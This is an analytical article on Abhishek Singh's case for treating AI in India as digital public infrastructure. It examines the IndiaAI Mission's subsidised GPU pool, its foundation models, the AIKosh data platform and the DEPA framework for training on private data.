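# Abhishek Singh's case for building AI in India as digital public infrastructure

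## Singh's argument and the systems it draws on

Abhishek Singh is an Indian civil servant who ran the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme, until 31 March 2026. In that post Singh argued that India should build AI the way it had built its digital identity and payment systems. The state would make sure a few costly foundations exist and everyone can use them, and companies, researchers and public agencies would build services on top. Officials call such foundations digital public infrastructure, or DPI. Singh's usual examples are Aadhaar, the biometric identity number; the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which transfers money instantly between bank accounts; and DigiLocker, which delivers official documents electronically.

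Singh joined the Indian Administrative Service, the country's senior civil service, in 1995. Between 2019 and 2024, according to South Asian Herald's *In Conversation with Rajesh Mehta* (2026), he headed the National e-Governance Division, the Digital India Corporation, the civil-service training body Karmayogi Bharat, and MyGov, the government's platform for consulting citizens. He then led the IndiaAI Mission and held a senior post at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. On 31 March 2026, a cabinet committee transferred him to the National Testing Agency, which runs national examinations, without naming a replacement (Business Today, 2026). He was still there in September, when he discussed a computer-based medical entrance exam in Hindustan Times' *NEET to move to computer-based test ‘very soon’, says NTA DG* (2026).

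The successor, Saurabh Vijay, took over in June, Asianet Newsable (2026) reported. Vijay also heads the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs Aadhaar, so one official now runs both the AI programme and one of the systems Singh wanted it to copy. In September, Business Standard's *UIDAI working on plans to take Aadhaar global, says CEO Saurabh Vijay* (2026) reported his plans to take Aadhaar abroad.

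### What Aadhaar, UPI and DigiLocker do

An Aadhaar check tests whether a person matches an Aadhaar number. A bank or welfare office sends UIDAI's central database the number together with the person's fingerprint or iris scan, a one-time PIN from their phone, or personal details such as a name. The database compares these with the record under that number and returns yes or no. According to UIDAI's *About Authentication*, the ordinary check returns no personal information, and the office must obtain the person's consent unless the law provides otherwise. The government may make the check a condition of receiving a subsidy. About 1.38 billion of India's 1.46 billion people have a number, according to NISG and EY's *Harnessing AI and digital public infrastructure (DPI) for Viksit Bharat* (2025), a report from a government-backed institute and a consultancy. IANS's *UIDAI prepares Aadhaar infrastructure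 for 300 million daily authentications* (2026) reports that UIDAI handles around 100 million checks a day.

UPI connects banks to one another. To pay a shopkeeper, a customer opens an app from any participating bank, scans a QR code or types a short address that stands in for the account number, and confirms with a PIN. The shopkeeper may use a different bank and a different app. According to UPI's operator, the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), a single app can draw on accounts at several banks, and the original design also let the payee request a payment, which the payer could accept or decline. NPCI began a pilot with 21 banks in April 2016. NISG and EY report that UPI accounted for 85% of India's digital transactions by late 2025.

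DigiLocker does for documents roughly what UPI does for money. A university or licensing office issues a digitally signed record, and the citizen fetches it and agrees to share it. The National e-Governance Division (NeGD), which Singh once led, operates the service. Under DigiLocker's (2025) terms for issuers, the division only carries the document and does not check its contents. According to NeGD, outside apps must prove that they have the user's permission, and the system logs every request. The government's Press Information Bureau (PIB) notes that rules from 2016 give documents issued this way the same legal standing as paper originals.

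The standard description of DPI dates from India's G20 presidency. In the G20's *Outcome Document and Chair's Statement* (2023), ministers from the member countries described it as "a set of shared digital systems that should be secure and interoperable". These systems can use open standards. They provide fair access to public or private services across a whole society, and operate under laws and rules meant to encourage inclusion, innovation and competition while respecting human rights. An annex adds that the key idea is "designing minimal digital building blocks" for others to combine, and that "public" can refer to benefit and access under public oversight, not necessarily to state ownership.

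Aadhaar, UPI and DigiLocker fit this description easily, since each does one narrow job in the same way for everyone who uses it. A pool of graphics chips or a large language model is a less obvious fit, but the description doesn't exclude them, because the ministers also called DPI an "evolving concept" that countries could adapt. Indian law doesn't settle the question either, since no statute defines DPI (Rajkotwala and Jadhav, 2026, *Before India Exports Digital Public Infrastructure, It Should Define It at Home*). Aadhaar has its own legislation, while UPI belongs to a company that operates with state endorsement but no dedicated law. Because the label is so loose, assessing Singh's comparison requires looking at how the systems work.

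### The IndiaAI Mission

The cabinet approved the Mission in March 2024 with a budget of Rs 10,371.92 crore (about 104 billion rupees), according to the official announcement, PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*. PIB's *Transforming India with AI* (2025) gives the period as five years. A unit of the Digital India Corporation, where Singh also once held a post, runs the programme.

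The IndiaAI Mission has seven pillars. Three supply the foundations in Singh's argument: computing power; AIKosh, a platform for shared datasets and models; and foundation models, which are large AI models, trained on broad data, that others adapt to particular uses. A fourth funds applications in fields such as health and farming. The other three fund skills (fellowships and teaching laboratories), startups, and "safe and trusted AI", which covers projects on bias, privacy and auditing.

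The cabinet's announcement promised "public AI compute infrastructure" but mentioned neither Aadhaar nor UPI. The comparison with those systems entered policy soon afterwards through Singh's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, who is responsible for electronics and IT. In July 2024 Vaishnaw told a summit in New Delhi that the government was taking the DPI approach to AI and would invest in a public platform offering datasets, protocols, legal frameworks and computing power, as reported in Inc42's *India Will Engage Startups For AI-Centric Digital Public Infrastructure* (2024). Singh went on to make the most detailed case for the idea, but it was government policy before he made any of the statements discussed below.

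### The argument, step by step

Singh set out the case most fully just before the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026, in an essay for the magazine Elets eGov and an interview with the trade magazine Voice&Data. When the interviewer asked whether the architecture of digital public infrastructure (DPI) could carry over to AI, he replied that "our AI strategy is based on the DPI story". He said India had built separate common layers for identity, payments and data, and applications then grew on "those common rails". In the essay, Singh says this worked because the systems were interoperable, open and trusted, so private firms could innovate on them while citizens used them directly.

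Singh argues that AI also has layers beneath its applications, namely compute, datasets and foundation models. Products as different as a hospital's diagnostic tool and a farmer's advice line both need chips to run on, data to learn from and a model to adapt. The comparison with the earlier three layers is about their position in the stack, and Singh does not suggest that compute resembles identity or that a dataset resembles a payment.

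Few organisations can afford all of this alone. "Compute is expensive. Not everyone can invest in it," Singh told Voice&Data, adding that datasets are critical and come from many sources. According to the essay, no startup, researcher or public agency should have to "solve the same foundational problems repeatedly". He had made a similar point on a podcast recorded at Davos in January 2026, saying "Compute should not be a problem that everybody solves", as quoted by The American Bazaar.

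Singh's argument for sharing AI's foundations differs from the argument for UPI. No bank could have built a useful UPI alone, however much it spent, because its customers need to pay people who bank elsewhere. A rich company, however, can build its own computing cluster or train its own model, and it loses nothing if its rivals do otherwise. Singh's case therefore rests on cost and wasted effort, and a subsidy could address both without creating a common standard. The part of the plan that most resembles UPI in this respect is the orchestration layer, software meant to connect applications to compute, data and models, which Singh calls "UPI for AI".

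Singh concludes that, with shared foundations, "innovation should happen at the application and impact layer". This implies that firms should compete on what they build, not on their access to chips or data. UPI only partly fits this principle. NPCI sets the network's rules and also promotes its own payment app, BHIM, in competition with the apps it regulates, which Rajkotwala and Jadhav object to. In the AI programme, there is also competition in supplying the foundations. India has one Aadhaar database and one UPI, but according to the essay, fourteen private companies supply the Mission's computing and twelve projects are building foundation models. "Shared" here means that the state helps many users reach several suppliers. That is compatible with the G20's broad sense of "public", but it differs from a single national system such as Aadhaar or UPI.

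Singh repeatedly cites Aadhaar and UPI as precedents, usually with DigiLocker. A foreword from December 2025 adds CoWIN, the Covid-19 vaccination platform. He does not cite MyGov as a model in any of these statements, and it appears only among the posts he held.

### Why the models should be Indian

Singh's case for paying for Indian foundation models depends on the premise that India should not rely wholly on systems that others control. Without Indian foundation models, he told Voice&Data, "you will remain dependent on foreign models and lack sovereign capability". Sparing startups the expense of training a model would not be enough to justify the spending, because the government could instead subsidise access to a foreign model or host one that its developer has released for anyone to run.

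The premise is as old as the Mission, since the cabinet's announcement of March 2024 named "tech sovereignty" as an aim. Singh's version is moderate. In a speech on 3 December 2025, covered in IANS's *India must catch up and leapfrog in AI*, he urged the software industry to develop Indian tools for generating code so that it would not rely entirely on foreign ones. On the Davos podcast he accepted that open models are valuable but emphasised strategic and sensitive uses, for which he said India should have models that it hosts itself or can fully explain and understand. In his essay, he calls for models that India can host, audit and govern within its own jurisdiction, and says that this "is not a rejection of openness or collaboration".

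Singh's view of sovereignty is defensible, but it covers only where a model runs and who may inspect it, not the hardware underneath. In March 2026, in Swissnex's *Looking Forward to Advancing New Delhi Summit Commitments with Switzerland*, Singh observed that one American company, Nvidia, controls much of the market for AI chips, that Nvidia depends on TSMC of Taiwan to make them, and that TSMC depends on the Dutch firm ASML for its machines. He found it reassuring that no single country controls the whole chain. But these dependencies are equally a reason to think that an Indian model on an Indian server still runs on hardware that India cannot make or replace.

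### Three claims that run together

When Singh links AI with DPI, he may be claiming that AI will improve the public systems India already has, that AI services will spread as widely as UPI, or that India should build AI itself as DPI. Any of these claims could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

Singh first argued that AI could improve India's existing DPI at the Nvidia AI Summit in Mumbai in October 2024, where he estimated that it could make DPI 50–60% more efficient. The summary published by IndiaAI, the Mission's own site, gives no baseline or method and uses "efficiency" and "effectiveness" interchangeably. It is unclear whether the figure refers to cost, time or the number of people served, so it is best read as a speaker's guess. He gave a more solid example in Bhashini, the government's translation and speech programme, which lets people use services by speaking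 in their own language. Singh returned to the theme in December 2025. In the speech of 3 December, he said that DPI had reshaped governance and now needed an AI layer to reach the people it still missed. In the foreword to the report by NISG and EY, he called embedding AI across the existing systems "the next frontier", without giving a percentage. None of this requires the state to share chips or fund models, since a foreign speech model could, in principle, make DigiLocker easier to use.

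In early 2025, an interviewer for Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission Set to Simplify the Common Man's Life Just Like UPI* noted that Vaishnaw often cited UPI's success, and asked Singh how IndiaAI would spread as widely. Singh described a farmer phoning to ask about the weather or the price of a crop at a particular market, and judged IndiaAI "comparable to UPI in its potential to drive digital empowerment at scale". This was a forecast of potential use, without figures. A year later, the essay set a goal of 100 million users, and the Voice&Data interview defined success by how many of some 500 million people outside the digital economy begin to use services through AI. UPI's growth tells us little about whether this will happen. UPI gave people a quicker way to make payments they already had to make, but a spoken advice service has to be good enough for farmers to call again.

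Singh's claim about how to build AI became central to what he said only in 2026. He made it at Davos in January, and the essay gave it a heading, "From Digital Public Infrastructure to AI Public Infrastructure". On 4 February, South Asian Herald quoted him saying of the thinking behind Aadhaar and UPI, "We are now applying the same thinking to AI." Vaishnaw made the same case at the summit on 18 February, promising a common structure on which several AI models could operate, according to Deccan Chronicle's *After UPI Success, India Plans Public Digital Infrastructure for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Until December, Singh had mostly presented DPI as something AI would improve, but he now presented it as the pattern for building AI. The change is probably more in presentation than in policy, since Vaishnaw had announced this approach in July 2024 and the Mission had been pooling computing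 power since well before Singh's speeches changed.

Singh makes all three claims in a single answer in the Voice&Data interview. He says that the AI programme is similar to DPI, that it extends the reach of DPI to people who cannot use online services, and that one can think of it as "DPI raised to the power of AI". That phrase blurs a useful distinction, because a voice service that helps someone fetch a certificate from DigiLocker extends DPI without necessarily being a foundation on which others can build.

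After the summit, Singh made a more modest claim than an AI equivalent of UPI. When Swissnex asked him in March 2026 whether there was a distinct "India model" of AI infrastructure, he described a way of financing it in which private companies invest in the computing and the government subsidises the people who use it. He still cited Aadhaar, UPI and DigiLocker, but now as proof that India can design and run large technology projects. The computing pool is the place to test this narrower claim.

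## The subsidised computing pool and the Indian models trained on it

The IndiaAI Mission offers graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, but private data-centre companies buy and operate most of them. The government approves the companies and their prices, decides who may rent the chips at those prices, and pays part of the rent.

### How the financing works

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) invited suppliers to apply in August 2024, and nineteen companies did. Ten passed the technical review, according to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). The lowest bid for each type of chip set its price. That bidder won approval first, and the others could supply the same chip if they matched the price. Approval lasts three years, with an optional fourth.

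Later rounds added suppliers and cut some prices. The second round took the pool to 34,333 GPUs, according to MeitY's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). It also cut the hourly price of the main version of Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to train large models, from Rs 170 to Rs 153. By early 2026, Singh put the pool at 38,000 GPUs, with just over 24,000 installed. The official total includes chips that suppliers have promised but not yet set up. In mid-2025, Outlook Business reported that two of the first ten suppliers, Jio Platforms and CtrlS, had yet to deploy theirs.

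Startups, researchers, students, small firms and government bodies can apply for subsidised computing. They sign in to the compute portal through DigiLocker or another government login, then submit a project proposal and an estimate of the computing they need. IndiaAI automatically approves requests below 5,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour), and a committee decides on larger ones each month. Successful applicants must start within 30 days, and they pay the supplier whatever the subsidy does not cover.

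Startups and researchers can get a subsidy of up to 40% of the cost. For foundation models, Singh's essay says the Mission covers computing costs fully, and Outlook Business also reported a 100% subsidy. Later sources give lower figures. Press Information Bureau's *India AI Stack* (2026) puts support for model builders at up to 25%, in a mix of grants and equity. For Sarvam AI, the first startup the government chose, veda.ng, a site that compiles parliamentary and press figures, cites a reported subsidy of Rs 98.68 crore on a bill of Rs 246.71 crore, or 40%. The bill was for 4,096 H100s over six months, or about Rs 138 per GPU-hour, which is almost exactly the six-month price in the first tender. Sarvam's is the best-documented case, and the company seems to have received the ordinary subsidy on the ordinary price rather than the full coverage Singh describes.

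### What Rs 65 an hour means

Singh usually compares Rs 65 per GPU-hour in India with $2–3 abroad. The Rs 65 is the price after the subsidy. In February 2025 the government told the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, that the suppliers' prices averaged Rs 115.85. In March it said in a reply to the Rajya Sabha (2025) that a 40% subsidy would be applied to these prices, which brings the average down to about Rs 70, before the second round cut some prices further. In July 2025 the government gave Rs 65 as the average and Rs 92 for an H100, as reported in Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission* (2025). The H100 figure confirms that these are subsidised prices, since Rs 92 is 60% of the H100's tender price of Rs 153.

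Singh compares a subsidised Indian price with an unsubsidised foreign one. The Indian average also includes weaker chips such as the L40S, listed at Rs 67.50 before subsidy in IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users*. An H100 at Rs 153 costs about $1.80 at the exchange rate implied by the minister's figures in Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates*. That is still cheap, but the gap with foreign prices is smaller than it is at Rs 65. Much of the saving came from the bidding. According to the February reply, suppliers' prices were on average 42% below market rates before any subsidy.

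A team that rents 64 GPUs for 30 days uses 46,080 GPU-hours. At Rs 65 per GPU-hour, it pays about Rs 30 lakh (3 million rupees), and the state adds roughly Rs 20 lakh. If the chips are H100s, the team pays about Rs 42 lakh and the state Rs 28 lakh. The job has to go to the committee because it reaches the 5,000-hour limit for automatic approval in a little over three days.

### How much of the pool is in use

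In July 2026 Vaishnaw told parliament that the Mission had supported 237 projects and sanctioned 93.18 lakh (about 9.3 million) GPU-hours, according to the news agency ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission* gave the number of projects in March as 190. The sanctioned time averages about 245 hours, or ten days, for each of 38,000 GPUs.

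The 93.18 lakh GPU-hours reported to parliament almost certainly leave out a large part of the programme. Sarvam's reported allocation alone is about 180 lakh GPU-hours, nearly twice that total. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* puts the subsidy allocated at Rs 1,325.87 crore, which would buy about 870 lakh hours even if the state paid the full H100 price for each one. The parliamentary total most likely excludes computing for foundation models. It also counts hours approved, and a team may use fewer. So the ten-day figure, which would be a dismal result for a pool more than a year old, doesn't show how busy the chips are.

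Direct counts are more useful, and they still show that most of the pool is idle. In February 2026, *Democratising Compute in India* (2026), by the Indian policy think tank Takshashila Institution, reported just over 300 users and 15,114 GPUs in use. The Economic Times, as cited by veda.ng, obtained lower figures from an IndiaAI letter to suppliers. Of the 33,099 GPUs committed, 12,638 had been assigned to users, who were running 7,418, or 22% of the total. Telecom Live's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) also put use at a fifth. Takshashila's higher number may include chips assigned to users who had not started using them. Demand was still weak in October, when a senior official said "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", as quoted in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

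Takshashila suspects that bureaucracy is a cause. Researchers need an h-index of at least 5 (five papers with five or more citations each) or an equivalent record, startups need official recognition and AI experience, and large requests must wait for the committee's approval. Telecom Live also blames slow installation and users' lack of money. The lack of money may be the hardest to fix, because faster approval would not help the team in the example find its Rs 30 lakh.

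Singh's essay nevertheless described "a clear path toward 100,000 GPUs within the next year". He wrote it in early 2026, so the deadline has not passed, but the target looks out of reach. On 17 February Vaishnaw promised another 20,000 GPUs within a week, according to Republic World's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs in a Week* (2026). In August commentators still put the pool at a little over 38,000, and the bidding round reported in October was for 10,000. Missing the target would do little harm while most of the existing chips are idle.

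### Where the comparison with UPI breaks down

UPI can carry one more payment at almost no cost, but a GPU-hour can be used by only one team, and somebody must pay for each additional hour. When chips are idle, a new user displaces nobody, but the subsidy bill still rises with every hour used. Unlike UPI users, teams using the computing pool don't benefit from others using it too.

Singh's answer is the financing model he described to Swissnex, in which companies invest and the state subsidises use. In his essay, he expected private investment of more than Rs 25,000 crore in a single year, with public money as a catalyst. This is a reasonable way to share the cost of computing power, which every user consumes. One advantage over a state-owned data centre is that the supplier bears the loss if nobody wants the chips.

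By October 2026 the government was taking back some of that risk. Business Standard reported that in the new round for 10,000 GPUs, the government would buy five years of GPU time from the winning bidders and allocate it to users as they applied. If that covers every hour on every chip, it would cost about Rs 5,000 crore at the earlier average price of Rs 115 per GPU-hour, before any payments from users. Officials also agreed to let suppliers sell computing worldwide at commercial rates, to keep them profitable until Indian demand grew. Singh's model attracted private capital, but the subsidy for users has not created enough demand to keep the resulting capacity in use.

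Takshashila proposes a design closer to UPI. Users would receive vouchers to spend with any cloud company that offered standard interfaces, and would have to publish the models and datasets they made in return. The present portal has neither feature. Vouchers would let users switch suppliers more easily, much as UPI lets people choose between payment apps, although they would not make a GPU-hour reusable.

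### Is computing the right thing to subsidise?

In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, the physicist Nishant Sahdev (2026) objects that computing takes over 40% of the mission's budget, citing an analysis by Takshashila's Bharath Reddy. The official breakdown given to the Rajya Sabha (2024) supports this figure. Subtracting the other listed items from the total leaves about Rs 4,563 crore for computing, or 44%, compared with Rs 199.55 crore for the datasets platform.

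Sahdev judges a subsidy by whether the same thing would happen without it. Competition between large companies makes computing cheaper every year, and a chip bought in 2026 will be scrap by the mid-2030s. But elderly speakers of small languages cannot be recorded once they have died. Sahdev accepts that researchers need machines and would keep some subsidy, but would spend additional money on recording speech and digitising public archives.

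A fall in prices by 2030 does not help a team that needs to train a model now. The original scheme also did not require the state to buy chips that lose their value. Suppliers own the chips, and the government can seek a lower price at each tender. In *GPU Shortage, Not Funds, Chokes India's AI Dreams*, the member of parliament Raghav Chadha argues that India has too few GPUs, calling a pool of about 34,000 very small for developing cutting-edge systems.

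This reply justifies the first rounds better than the latest one. Committing to five years of GPU time gives up much of the benefit of falling prices. Chadha may be right that teams cannot get thousands of linked chips at once, but expanding a mostly idle pool will not necessarily fix that. Sahdev therefore has the stronger case on further spending. There is still time to act on it, since IndiaAI had received only Rs 400.94 crore, or 3.9% of the planned budget, by 9 February 2026, according to a parliamentary reply that veda.ng cites.

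### The models and whether they are open

The Mission had received 506 proposals for foundation models by the end of April 2025. By July 2026 it had selected twenty, twelve for large models and eight for small ones. Among the selected teams, Sarvam has launched models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and BharatGen, a project led by the engineering institute IIT Bombay, has launched multilingual models. Gnani.AI has produced a speech-to-speech model and Avataar AI a video generator. Singh told Swissnex that Indian models now beat OpenAI's and Google's on "certain multilingual benchmarks", though he did not name the tests or give scores.

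Unlike a GPU-hour, a finished model isn't used up when someone uses it. If its developer publishes the weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Many others could then build on what the computing subsidy produced, so the terms of release matter more to Singh's argument than the number of chips.

Singh and the ministry promised open-source models. MeitY's May 2025 announcement made that commitment for Sarvam's and Soket AI's models, each planned at 120 billion parameters, but not for Gnani's or Gan AI's projects. In August 2026 the government told parliament that applicants would keep the intellectual property in all twenty models, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Each company can therefore choose whether to publish its model under an open licence, and Takshashila found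 no general duty on users of the pool to share what they make. ANI's accounts of the July and August parliamentary replies show that Sarvam and BharatGen released models, but give no licences for them, so it is unclear whether those models are open-source as promised.

In June 2026, Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission* reported that the government was set to acquire a small stake in Sarvam through convertible instruments tied to the computing subsidy. The shares would give taxpayers part of any profit but would not give other developers the right to use Sarvam's models.

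### The dispute over Chinese models

On 17 November 2026, Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reported that Sarvam's co-founder, Vivek Raghavan, had warned against depending on foreign AI. The same week, Sarvam launched Token Factory, a service hosted on computers in India that gives customers access to several AI models through one interface. Some of the models were Chinese, and Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) reported that critics asked whether a company with preferential access to subsidised GPUs should build a business on foreign models.

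The government denied any misuse. According to Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026), it said it had supported the development of Indian models, which was separate from the company's commercial services. Sarvam said Token Factory ran on GPUs bought with private investment, and if so, the complaint about subsidised chips is unfounded.

The complaint about sovereignty is harder to dismiss. Singh had asked for models that India could host, audit and govern within its own jurisdiction. A Chinese model with published weights, running on an Indian server, meets the first condition and lets India control how companies use it. Auditing it is more difficult, because the weights alone do not reveal what data it was trained on. Singh also wanted India to build its own models. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, accept that the questions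 about Sarvam are legitimate but put more weight on the policy that shaped its choices. In their view, India has backed selected companies without building the wider industry they need. Token Factory does suggest that customers want more than Sarvam's own models, and a training subsidy cannot by itself create demand for the models it produces.

### A shared pool for poorer countries

Singh wants to extend the approach abroad. He told Swissnex in March 2026 that a working group at the New Delhi summit had proposed shared computing for the Global South, and that many countries were interested in India's way of financing it. The plan would need funding and help from development banks and the United Nations. He hoped to have a framework ready by the next summit, in Geneva.

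An international pool would face the same costs as the Indian one, but no single government would pay the subsidy or decide whose projects come first. India's own pool has spare chips that could serve other countries sooner than an international pool could. Its suppliers may now sell to those countries, but they would charge commercial rates, which the users Singh has in mind are the least able to pay.

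## AIKosh and the planned "UPI for AI"

Data and finished models are easier to share than GPU time. AIKosh, which holds the Mission's shared datasets and models, opened in March 2025. The orchestration layer, Singh's "UPI for AI", is still a plan.

### What a developer finds on AIKosh

Anyone can search the catalogue, but downloading a file requires an account, which most people open through DigiLocker. AIKosh's *User Manual* sets out three levels of access. Any registered user can download an open dataset at once. To get a restricted one, the user must explain why they want it, and the contributor decides whether to share it. If the contributor has not replied after five days, the user can appeal, and after five more days the system passes the request to AIKosh's support team. Only the contributor can download a private dataset.

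The contributor also picks a licence from eighteen options. Some allow any use, others forbid commercial use or modified versions, and the last two are "Other" and "NA". "Open" on AIKosh therefore means a user can download the file, but a startup still has to check whether the licence lets it build a product on that file.

Contributors must belong to an organisation. IndiaAI's *What is AIKosh?* invites universities, companies and non-profits to offer non-personal, anonymised data. An administrator at the organisation must approve each entry, and then AIKosh's staff must approve it too. In a March reply to the Rajya Sabha (2025), the government said that data owners set the conditions of access and that it did not envisage letting anyone sell data on the platform. Companies therefore have little reason to contribute valuable datasets.

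Developers can also work on AIKosh itself, using notebooks, which are web pages for writing and running Python code on the platform's datasets and models. They can run database queries on tables without altering the originals, and use a personal key to let their own software fetch files automatically. These tools are useful for exploring data or for student projects, but developers who want to train a large model must apply separately for GPUs.

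AIKosh offers contributors three tools for removing personal details from data. ARX and an in-house toolkit work on tables, and Presidio also handles ordinary text. By May 2026, ARX had 70 downloads, the in-house toolkit 78 and Presidio 22. These low numbers do not prove that anyone uploaded uncleaned data, because contributors may have their own methods. In Outlook Business' *India Has Become the World's Third Biggest AI Ecosystem*, Singh said, "We ensure that all personally identifiable information is carefully removed". But some organisations keep their data on their own computers and let AIKosh users fetch it from there, and AIKosh's manual makes those organisations solely responsible for masking anything sensitive.

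### Many datasets, few downloads

Early in 2026 Singh said AIKosh held over 7,000 datasets and 400 models, and set a target of 20,000 datasets within a year. The Press Information Bureau's *Democratising AI in India* (2026), dated 10 February, gives official totals of 7,541 datasets and 273 models across 20 sectors. Singh's dataset figure is consistent with the official one, but his model figure is almost 50% higher.

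AIKosh had about 300 datasets in March 2025 and 3,528 by mid-November, according to the Centre for Society and Policy (2026) at the Indian Institute of Science. It then added about 4,000 in three months. At that pace it would pass 20,000 within another nine months, so the target is realistic. However, the platform could reach it without making much new data available, because contributors can list datasets that are already on Kaggle or Hugging Face, two international sites where developers share data and models. For a Kaggle dataset, AIKosh copies the description and links to the original. The official total does not separate such entries from data that was previously inaccessible.

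AIKosh gets little use for the size of its catalogue. By December 2025 it had recorded 385,000 visits, 11,000 registered users and 26,000 downloads, according to the Press Information Bureau. *IndiaAI Datasets Platform (AIKosh) 2025*, from the Delhi research institute IMPRI, lists 5,500 datasets and 251 models at around that time. That is between four and five downloads per item, and fewer than two and a half per user. These figures may not include work done inside the notebooks. Use was also growing fast, since IMPRI's earlier count, also from late 2025, showed about half as many users and downloads.

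It is harder to find out what people have built with AIKosh. IMPRI reports that hackathons, student projects and BharatGen draw on the platform, but it does not name a model trained mainly on AIKosh data. Digital Watch's *IIT Bombay and BharatGen lead AI push with cultural datasets* describes 37 datasets and models that BharatGen and IIT Bombay have contributed to the platform, including text from 30 ancient works on subjects such as astronomy and medicine. That text has 1.5 million words, about as many as fifteen or twenty novels. This is far too little to train a language model from scratch, but it could help adapt or test one. Sahdev wants the Mission to fund this kind of digitisation, and few companies would have paid for it.

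### How good the data is

AIKosh gives datasets an AI-readiness score. For tables, it also shows statistics such as the number of missing values and the average of each column. A developer can use these to spot a half-empty column, but not a mistyped crop price.

Singh concedes that much government data lacks standard metadata (descriptions of what a file contains and where it came from) and that software often cannot access the data directly. The Centre for Society and Policy found the same problems on data.gov.in, the government's older open-data portal, where many datasets are PDFs or loosely structured tables without consistent documentation. For AIKosh, the Centre measured the number of datasets and their spread across sectors, but not their accuracy. Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud computing in India, supported the study. Without an outside audit, users have only the platform's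 own score to rely on. Such an audit could apply the international standards on data quality for machine learning, four parts of which the Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted.

Machine access has improved for official statistics, at least. In February 2026 the National Statistics Office released a trial version of a service that lets AI systems query them directly, according to the Press Information Bureau. The service uses the Model Context Protocol, an international standard for connecting AI models to outside data and tools.

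### Training on data without handing it over

The most useful data for a medical or lending tool is usually personal, and AIKosh accepts it only if it is anonymised first. During 2026 the government looked for other ways to make such data available. In July Vaishnaw said the government might begin with a pilot data trust at IIT Hyderabad, as reported in Prokerala's *Govt considers pilot AI data trust at IIT Hyderabad* (2026). The trust would hold datasets for particular sectors and lend them to startups and researchers under set rules. On 20 August the Mission held a workshop on AIKosh for officials, companies and academics. The official account, News On AIR's *IndiaAI Mission organises workshop on AIKosh to strengthen India's AI-ready data ecosystem* (2026), describes speeches on the importance of data but no new datasets or commitments.

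A more developed proposal followed at the end of October, when the ministry and iSPIRT, a technology think tank, released a handbook they had written on using the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) for AI training. According to iSPIRT's *DEPA is India's structural response to AI's prevailing political economy*, DEPA began in 2021 with India's Account Aggregator system. That system lets people consent to a lender seeing their bank records. The training version is for bulk data with identifying details removed. The handbook already describes it as India's digital public infrastructure for AI, but Abrar (2026) reported in *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* that it was still a draft framework.

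The handbook starts from a "Data Deadlock", in which hospitals, banks and agencies hold back their data because sharing it puts their business and people's privacy at risk, they have no trusted way to do it, and the costs often outweigh the benefits. Deleting names doesn't solve the privacy problem, because someone who knows a patient's age, district and date of admission may still be able to identify the record. Deleting those details as well makes the data less useful.

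Suppose a company wants to train a tool on chest X-rays from several hospitals. It would find the X-rays through a data exchange platform, then sign an electronic contract with each hospital whose terms software can enforce. The training would run in what iSPIRT's *DEPA-Training* calls a confidential clean room, an isolated computing environment that can provide cryptographic proof that nobody has tampered with it. A hospital could insist on that proof before releasing its images. The company would receive the trained model without ever seeing the X-rays.

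A finished model can still reveal private information, because models sometimes memorise examples. DEPA addresses this with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the result. In its simplest form, adding or removing one patient's record may change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, the probability can rise by about 10%. At ε = 5, it can rise almost 150-fold, which guarantees very little privacy. Engineers achieve a low ε by capping the influence of each record and adding random noise, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. DEPA's privacy protection will therefore depend on the ε each contract permits.

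Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's principal scientific adviser, summed up the idea as "the model travels to the data", according to Webindia123's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026). In practice, the model and the data may meet somewhere else. The demonstration in iSPIRT's *DEPA for Training* requires a subscription to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, an awkward dependence for a country seeking sovereign AI. According to the same page, the software is unfinished and should not be used in production.

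At the launch, iSPIRT's co-founder Sharad Sharma compared it to the announcement of UPI in February 2016, two months before UPI's pilot began. Rediff's *India's DEPA Framework* (2026) reports that DEPA's pilots, in finance and healthcare, were still being planned. They also face an incentive problem that UPI did not, because a hospital that joins DEPA mainly helps somebody else's product, while a bank that joined UPI gave its own customers a new service. Rediff lists incentive models among the future plans, and these may matter as much as the cryptography. Until a pilot has run, the handbook's estimate that DEPA could help unlock $500 billion for India's economy by 2030 deserves little weight.

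### What "UPI for AI" would be

Singh told Voice&Data that someone building a healthcare application, for example, could use the orchestration layer to plug into common infrastructure "instead of worrying about compute, datasets and model selection". He said the Mission was still building the layer, and that it would allow inference, the running of finished models, at large scale.

At present, the X-ray company has to search AIKosh, apply for GPUs, choose and test a model, and deal with the chip supplier. With an orchestration layer, its software would presumably send one request in a standard form instead. The layer would find a suitable model and an available chip, check that the company had permission to use any data involved, and return the result. Singh did not explain how the layer would do any of this.

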